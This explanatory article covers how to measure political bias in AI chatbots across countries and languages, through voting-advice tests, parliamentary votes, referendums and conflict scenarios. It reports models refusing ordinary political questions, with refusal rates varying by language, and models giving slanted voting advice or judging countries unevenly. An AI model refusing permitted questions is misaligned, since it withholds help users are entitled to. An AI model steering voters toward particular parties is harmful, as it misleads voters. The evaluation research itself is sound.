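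| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | It cannot adapt to what a user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | It can reinforce the user's existing bias |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leans | Contradictory answers can confuse people |

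Some definitions of neutrality conflict. A model cannot both treat all users alike and mirror each user's politics, so an evaluator who tests for one will fail a model that does the other.

The researchers decided which response suited each type of question, then tested four models. They wanted direct answers about voting and universal human rights, refusals of harmful requests, and a range of views on questions of political opinion. GPT-4o gave a range of views on 99.3% of the opinion questions. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without acknowledging it in 20.8% of its answers to those questions, and Llama 3.3 did so in 8.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the opposite error, presenting several viewpoints on universal rights in 68.8% of answers and avoiding the question in another 16.7%. In a brief on the same work, Stanford HAI reports that, of ten models, the open-source ones showed more bias overall.

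GPT-4o also labelled all the answers, including its own, and came closest to the researchers' targets. Human checks on a small sample found only 75% agreement, so small differences between models mean little. The targets are also debatable. Fisher and colleagues asked for a direct answer on universal rights, which treats those rights as settled, but some governments and political movements do not see them that way.

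Andrew Hall's research gives a practical reason to aim for balance anyway. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in his survey with Westwood and Grimmer, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. Stray and colleagues similarly found that participants strongly disliked 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 7% of the default answers and 14% of those that argued for one side.

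But readers' approval does not show that an answer is neutral in its effects. Hall concedes in an interview with Harrison that a neutral stance could reinforce the status quo, which is a slant of its own. For example, an answer that gives each side of the abortion debate equal space and recommends nothing may do slightly more to preserve the current law than a persuasive case for changing it would, whether that law bans abortion or permits it. Hall sees "no clean solution" and advises companies to decide which values are non-negotiable and where they are willing to be neutral.

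## Why one country's left-right axis is not enough

A left-right axis reduces a set of political positions to one number. This works only if positions on different issues go together, so that a person's view on taxes is a good guide to their views on immigration, abortion and policing. In symbols, the axis assumes that:

position on issue i = aᵢ + bᵢ × θ + error

Here θ is the person's place on the axis, aᵢ is the position someone at zero takes on issue i, and bᵢ is how sharply the issue divides left from right. θ predicts most of a person's views if the errors are small, but two people with the same θ can disagree about almost everything if the errors are large.

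A single axis captures less of the difference between people when their views on separate issues are less correlated. If views on taxes and immigration vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, the best single axis captures (1 + 0.9) / 2, or 95%, of the differences between people on those two issues. With a correlation of 0.2, it captures 60%. With no correlation, it captures 50%, the same as a question about taxes alone.

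American politicians' positions on different issues are highly correlated. A member of Congress who wants lower taxes usually also wants tighter border controls and fewer limits on guns. Many voters and some whole parties are less consistent. Germany's BSW, which split from the left-wing party Die Linke, supports both generous social spending and restrictions on immigration. Libertarians support both low taxes and legal drugs. Some positions also have supporters on both sides. Left-wing Democrats and populist Republicans have both proposed breaking up the largest technology companies, so a grader who labels a chatbot's support for that policy "left" or "right" tells readers very little.

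### Placing models among US politicians

The most detailed recent attempt to put chatbots on an American axis is in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. It uses 136 policy proposals in 18 areas, including healthcare, immigration and trade. Each question shows the model two proposals, and the model must choose the one it would prefer the US government to implement. There are 9,180 possible pairs, so the program picks the most informative ones and estimates from the answers how much the model values each proposal. It uses a Thurstone model, in which:

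P(chooses A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is the average value of a proposal to the model, σ is how much that value varies from one choice to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If A's average exceeds B's by an amount equal to the denominator, the model chooses A 84% of the time.

The result is a list of 136 values for each model. The researchers had similar lists for 38 American politicians and party platforms. They used principal component analysis to find the line along which the 38 differ most, then placed the models on that line. The line accounts for 76.6% of the variation among the 38. Negative scores are on the Democratic side.

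| | Who or what | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Democrat | −11.6 | +2.1 |
| Joe Biden | Democrat | −9.4 | −3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | AI model | −8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AI model | −5.0 | −3.1 |
| Tulsi Gabbard | Former Democrat | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | AI model | +3.0 | −0.9 |
| Mitt Romney | Republican | +9.5 | −2.6 |
| Donald Trump | Republican | +9.7 | −0.4 |
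| Marjorie Taylor Greene | Republican | +10.6 | +1.9 |

Claude Opus 4.7 is on the Democratic side, like GPT-5.5, but nearer the middle. Grok 4.3 is on the Republican side, though 6.5 points from Romney.

The second dimension shows some of what the left-right axis leaves out. On this dimension, Ocasio-Cortez, who is on the left of the Democratic Party, is 5.5 points from Biden but only 0.2 points from Greene, who is on the populist right. Biden and Romney are also close together, with Claude between them. The dimension seems to separate party establishments from their more rebellious wings, but the researchers do not interpret it, and Trump's score near zero does not fit that reading well.

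Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, simulated the politicians' preferences, so the axis is based on a language model's output rather than the politicians' own answers. A simulator that relies on party stereotypes would make each party look more united than it is and increase the share of variation that one dimension captures. The table shows some sign of this, since Romney and Trump are only 0.2 points apart although they have disagreed publicly over tariffs. The simulator's information is also out of date and misses, for example, Gabbard's move to the Republican Party in 2024.

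When Claude refused to choose between two proposals, the program counted the refusal as indifference, which may make Claude seem more moderate than the choices it did make. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused so often on close comparisons that the researchers left it out. Zero in this kind of analysis is normally the average of the sample rather than a neutral point, so a list with more Democrats would have moved every model to the right.

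The ranking is still useful for comparing models on American policy, because all of them were tested with the same simulated politicians. It can't show where a model would fall on another country's left-right axis.

### One answer in three countries

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about healthcare with "The government should offer a public health insurance plan that anyone can join, and private insurers should continue to compete with it."

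| Country | Existing system and dispute | Label |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Many Democrats want to add such a plan, and Republicans oppose it | Left |
| Germany | Public and private insurers already exist side by side. The Christian Democrats defend this, while the Social Democrats, Greens and Die Linke want one system for everyone | Right |
| Denmark | Taxes pay for healthcare for all residents, with broad support across parties. Competing insurers would be a move towards the market | Right |

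The same answer gets opposite labels because graders in each country compare it with different alternatives. Other answers lean in one country but have no clear lean in another. Support for abolishing the death penalty leans left in the United States. It has no clear lean in Germany or Denmark, because every member of the European Union has abolished the death penalty and the main parties in both countries accept this.

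An American grader would label a German chatbot left-leaning for defending policies that German conservatives support. Across many questions, the chatbot could be rated strongly left-leaning by American standards even though it agrees with the German centre-right.

### Voting advice with many parties

In multi-party elections, a net left-right figure can also leave out a lot. Researchers in Denmark tested several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, in February and March 2026. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, the models' own answers to a questionnaire for election candidates placed them in the centre or left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

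The researchers then built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and the free-market Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the right-of-centre Conservatives, Venstre or Denmark Democrats first.

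The announcement gives no percentages, so the figures here are invented. Suppose each of the three favoured parties gains five points compared with a fair matching, and each of the other three loses five. The left gains five points in total and the right loses ten, so the net lean moves 15 points to the left. That figure would hide the gain for Liberal Alliance, whose economic policies are about as far from the Red–Green Alliance's as any in parliament. A fair matching may also recommend some parties more often than others, because more of the fictitious voters may hold those parties' views.

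German researchers had earlier used voting-advice questionnaires for this purpose. *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a test of four Llama models and one Mistral model on the Wahl-O-Mat, a government-funded tool that compares a user's answers with those of political parties. The models could agree, disagree or stay neutral on each statement in the version for the 2024 European election. All five were closest to left-wing parties, and the larger models were more partisan than the smaller ones. Those models are now old, but *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a later study that found over 75% alignment with left-wing parties on the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2025 election.

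Advice to voters can lean differently from a model's own answers. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in that election. Each person had stated a position from 1 to 11 on social spending, immigration and climate policy, and the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers compared Gemini's advice with a formula that many voting-advice tools resemble:

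closeness to party j = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁ⱼ| + w₂|x₂ − z₂ⱼ| + w₃|x₃ − z₃ⱼ|)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to political scientists, and w is the issue's importance to the voter. The recommended party is the one with the score nearest zero.

Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, while the formula recommended it to 19%. Just under 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. The extra AfD recommendations went mostly to people whom the formula had matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP. When the formula chose Die Linke and Gemini did not, Gemini usually chose the Social Democrats. Most of the errors therefore replaced one party with another on the same side of the left-right axis. An evaluator who counted only recommendations for left-wing and right-wing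 parties would have missed much of the AfD's ten-point advantage.

These numbers do not show that Gemini prefers the AfD. Atkinson and Saproza suggest, for example, that Gemini may place the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would lead it to match voters with strict views to other parties. The expert ratings date from 2024 and could be wrong too. According to the paper, Gemini received only preferences and priorities, but the description of the data files suggests that they listed each person's vote. Copying those votes would have brought the AfD's share closer to 15%, so it can't explain the excess.

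The formula also shows why parties like the BSW are hard to place. An invented voter wants high social spending (9) and strict limits on immigration (10), and gives both an importance of 5. The table leaves out climate policy and places each party on a single axis by averaging its positions on the two issues, measured from the scale's midpoint of 6.

| Invented party | Social spending | Immigration limits | Place on one axis | Weighted distance from the voter |
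|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 3 | 3.5 left | 40 |
| Centre | 6 | 6 | 0 | 35 |
| Right | 3 | 10 | 3.5 right | 30 |
| High spending, strict limits | 9 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

On the single axis, the voter is 0.5 points right of the centre and equally close to the last party and the centre party. But the last party matches the voter almost perfectly, and the centre party is a worse choice than the right-wing one.

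Chatbots can also misjudge which party holds which views. Before Hungary's 2026 election, the campaign group Liberties wrote five sets of beliefs, each matching one party's answers to a Hungarian voting-advice tool. It gave each set to ChatGPT and Gemini ten times for each of two kinds of question, and both chatbots often failed to identify the matching party. An evaluator who finds that a chatbot rarely recommends a small party should therefore check whether the chatbot can describe the party's positions correctly before calling the result a bias.

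### Votes in parliaments and referendums

Parliamentary votes give evaluators many more questions than a questionnaire does, and they also record each party's position. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They removed the motions' introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and kept only the proposals.

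In all three countries the models agreed most with parties on the left and least with those on the right, such as the PVV in the Netherlands and VOX in Spain. A habit of voting yes could produce part of this pattern. A model that votes yes on every motion, regardless of content, agrees 70% of the time with a party that supports 70% of motions, but only 40% of the time with a party that supports 40%. Researchers using this method should therefore publish how often each model and each party votes yes.

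Chen and colleagues also placed the models on two axes. One runs from the economic left to the economic right. The other, which political scientists call GAL-TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian values to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. Experts had already rated most of the parties from 0 to 10 on both axes. The researchers used those ratings to fit a formula that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied the formula to the models' votes.

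In the Netherlands, the two axes gave different results. On economics, the models scored about 4 to 6, which the researchers describe as the range of progressive and centre-left parties. On the cultural axis, they scored about 5 to 6, near the Christian Democrats, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. This cultural result does not fit well with the paper's general conclusion that the models hold liberal-progressive cultural values. In Norway, by contrast, the models were close to the progressive parties on both axes.

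The Dutch scores may not reflect moderate cultural views either. This kind of formula tends to place voters who answer erratically near the average of the parties, and most of the models were small and are now old. A model that guesses can therefore appear moderate, as the smallest models did on the Political Compass.

The researchers then attributed each motion to a party and measured how much this changed a model's support:

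party effect = share of motions supported with the party's name − share supported without it

If a model supports 60% of motions with no party named and 52% when the prompt attributes them to VOX, the effect is −8 points. Negative effects were strongest and most consistent for right-wing parties, and GPT-4o mini showed them in all three countries. This comparison gives more direct evidence of unequal treatment than agreement with a party's votes does, because the motion stays the same and a general tendency to vote yes cancels out.

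In Switzerland's multi-party system too, the choice of questions can change which parties a model appears closest to. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, 66 models answered Smartvote, a national voting-advice questionnaire, and generally agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. When eight leading models were asked to vote on 48 real referendums, most were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. They agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, on the questionnaire, but 22 points less in the referendums.

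The paper does not conclude that the models' ideology changed. Left-wing parties in Switzerland recommend change more often, so a model that tends to reject specific proposals will vote more like the centre-right. The referendums also allowed only yes or no answers, while Smartvote had four options.

The first two dimensions captured 66.8% of the variation in answers from 184 members of the Swiss parliament, less than a single dimension captured in the American data. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, and the Swiss members answered for themselves while a language model simulated the Americans. The gap may therefore exaggerate how much simpler American politics is.

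### How the language of the question changes the result

The Swiss referendums are an unusually clean test of whether language changes a chatbot's answers, because the government publishes its official explanations in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Translation errors by the researchers therefore cannot explain a change in the answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the referendums, Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58.3% and Mistral Large on 50%. Answers chosen by coin toss would match in all four languages 12.5% of the time.

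Mistral voted yes on 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. But it refused 42% of the Romansh requests, and counting those as no votes would lower the 82% to about 48%. The models' answers in German and French did not differ in the way German-speaking and French-speaking voters do, so the models do not seem to have adopted the politics of each language's speakers.

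Refusals can also depend on language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referendum questions in German when given only a short summary, but 54% in Romansh. An older study that the paper cites found that Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of those refusals.

The training text is one likely reason a model's answers change with the language of the question. Alali and colleagues suggest that a model asked in Turkish relies more on Turkish documents, which may support Turkey's side in the dispute over Aegean islands more often than Greek documents do. In the early Wahl-O-Mat test, models gave more neutral answers in English than in German. One of the researchers suggested that models may behave more as their developers intend in English, the language they were mainly trained in.

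The language of a question can change a chatbot's answer in ways that a left-right axis does not show. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested 13 models in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. The models gave their opinions on the 62 Political Compass statements in their own words, and a classifier converted each opinion into a degree of agreement. GPT models scored as libertarian left in English and authoritarian left in the Pakistani languages. An economic left-right axis alone would have placed them on the left in both cases.

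Language may not be the only cause. The researchers adapted the statements to Pakistani culture but used the original test in English, so both the language and the content changed. The classifier may also read some languages less accurately than others. Nadeem and colleagues give the example of an Urdu answer whose religious wording could be misread as support for violence. An evaluator could separate these causes by testing the adapted statements again in English translation and having native speakers label a sample of answers in each language.

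The word "authoritarian" is also questionable. Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models three political quizzes, ten times each. The social scores from the Political Compass barely correlated with a separate measure of support for state authority (0.05), but they correlated negatively with a measure of cultural progressivism (−0.64). If the same holds in Pakistani languages, the GPT models may have become more traditional about religion and family without becoming more supportive of a powerful state.

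Some biases persist across languages. *Clash of Languages*, for example, found unequal hedging in all 16 languages it tested. An evaluator has to check whether each result holds across languages instead of assuming that English represents every language or that every language is different.

### Conflicts that are not between left and right

In disputes between countries, left and right may not apply. An American who thinks a chatbot is too favourable to Israel or to the Palestinians may associate this with a political party, but neither side in a dispute between Ethiopia and Eritrea is obviously left-wing. It is more useful to measure whether the chatbot applies the same standards to both countries.

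Abboud and colleagues tested this by turning their swapped conflict descriptions into 5,600 pairs of English prompts. The 61 scenarios covered war crimes, genocide, aggression and other violations of international law. Seven models classified each act under international law, rated its severity, or defended one of the two sides. A grader compared the paired answers on wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility. Each difference scored up to 3 points, so a total of 0 meant equal treatment and 15 meant the greatest possible difference.

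The models' averages for countries in tension or open conflict ranged from 2.87 to 4.96. Every model scored 0.50 to 2.11 points lower on a control group of fictional countries and countries without a recent conflict. The answers still differed somewhat when the researchers changed only the opening sentence. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that difference for countries in tension or conflict, but only 0.57 for the controls.

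Treatment was most uneven for China and Taiwan (5.33 on average), followed by Russia and Ukraine (5.24) and Israel and Palestine (4.85). Ethiopia and Eritrea had the lowest average, at 2.89. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba were especially uneven in scenarios involving China, scoring 1.63 and 2.43 points higher there than on other conflict pairs. For the other models, this difference was at most 0.55.

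Alibaba's models were uneven partly because they sometimes rejected a scenario as false for only one of the countries. When the researchers excluded pairs with refusals or rejected premises, the average for the most uneven model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 4.96 to 3.27. Even in the remaining pairs, the model described and judged the same acts differently for different countries. The test does not show how the models would answer in Chinese, Russian or Hebrew, but the Swiss and Pakistani results suggest that some could behave differently in those languages.

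### What to report instead of one axis

Evaluators can replace the single axis with distances to each party, two separate axes, a report on each issue, or a profile of values. All four keep information that a single number discards, but they need more data or are harder to read.

| Method | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to each national party | Every party's current position on the questions | Fifteen figures for the Netherlands are hard to compare, and a habit of agreeing can distort them |
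| Economic and cultural axes | Questions on both subjects and expert ratings of the parties | An average on one axis can still hide opposite views, such as support for both abortion rights and strict immigration limits |
| Issue-by-issue report | Enough questions on every issue | There is no simple overall ranking |
| Profile of values | A questionnaire that measures each value separately | Scores depend heavily on the questionnaire, and readers may not know what they mean for policy |

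Measuring lean on more than one axis can take many more questions. If about 190 questions are enough to measure one net lean to within 10 points, measuring economic and cultural axes separately takes about 380, and measuring ten issues takes 1,900. Testing more issues also produces more false alarms. If a model has no lean on any of 20 issues and the evaluator uses the usual 95% margin for each, about one issue will appear to show a lean by chance.

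Value profiles seem the easiest to use across borders because they do not depend on any country's parties. The 8 Values quiz that Sakhawat and colleagues used, for example, has separate scales for economics, foreign policy, civil liberties and social change. But scales with the same name may measure different things in different quizzes. Economic scores from the Political Compass and the SapplyValues quiz had a correlation of only 0.55, so each explained about 30% of the variation in the other. A profile should therefore include examples of the answers behind each score.

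For most purposes, it is best to record results issue by issue. An evaluator can later use these results to calculate distances to parties or positions on two axes, and can recalculate them when a party changes its policy. Nobody can recover the separate results from a published average. The evaluator can also choose a main summary that suits the reader, such as party distances for voters in Denmark or Germany, two axes for a comparison of European models, or the chatbot's treatment of each country for questions about a war.

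A US left-right label is still adequate when the question, the audience and the dispute are all American and the two parties clearly disagree. The Algorithms+Elections Project could reasonably rate ChatGPT's answers on a scale from Democratic to Republican, because its participants asked about Senate candidates and the administration just before a US election. The same scale would suit a federal agency checking whether a chatbot treats both parties' tax plans fairly. It would not suit the agency's questions about Taiwan, or a Danish company's use of the same chatbot.
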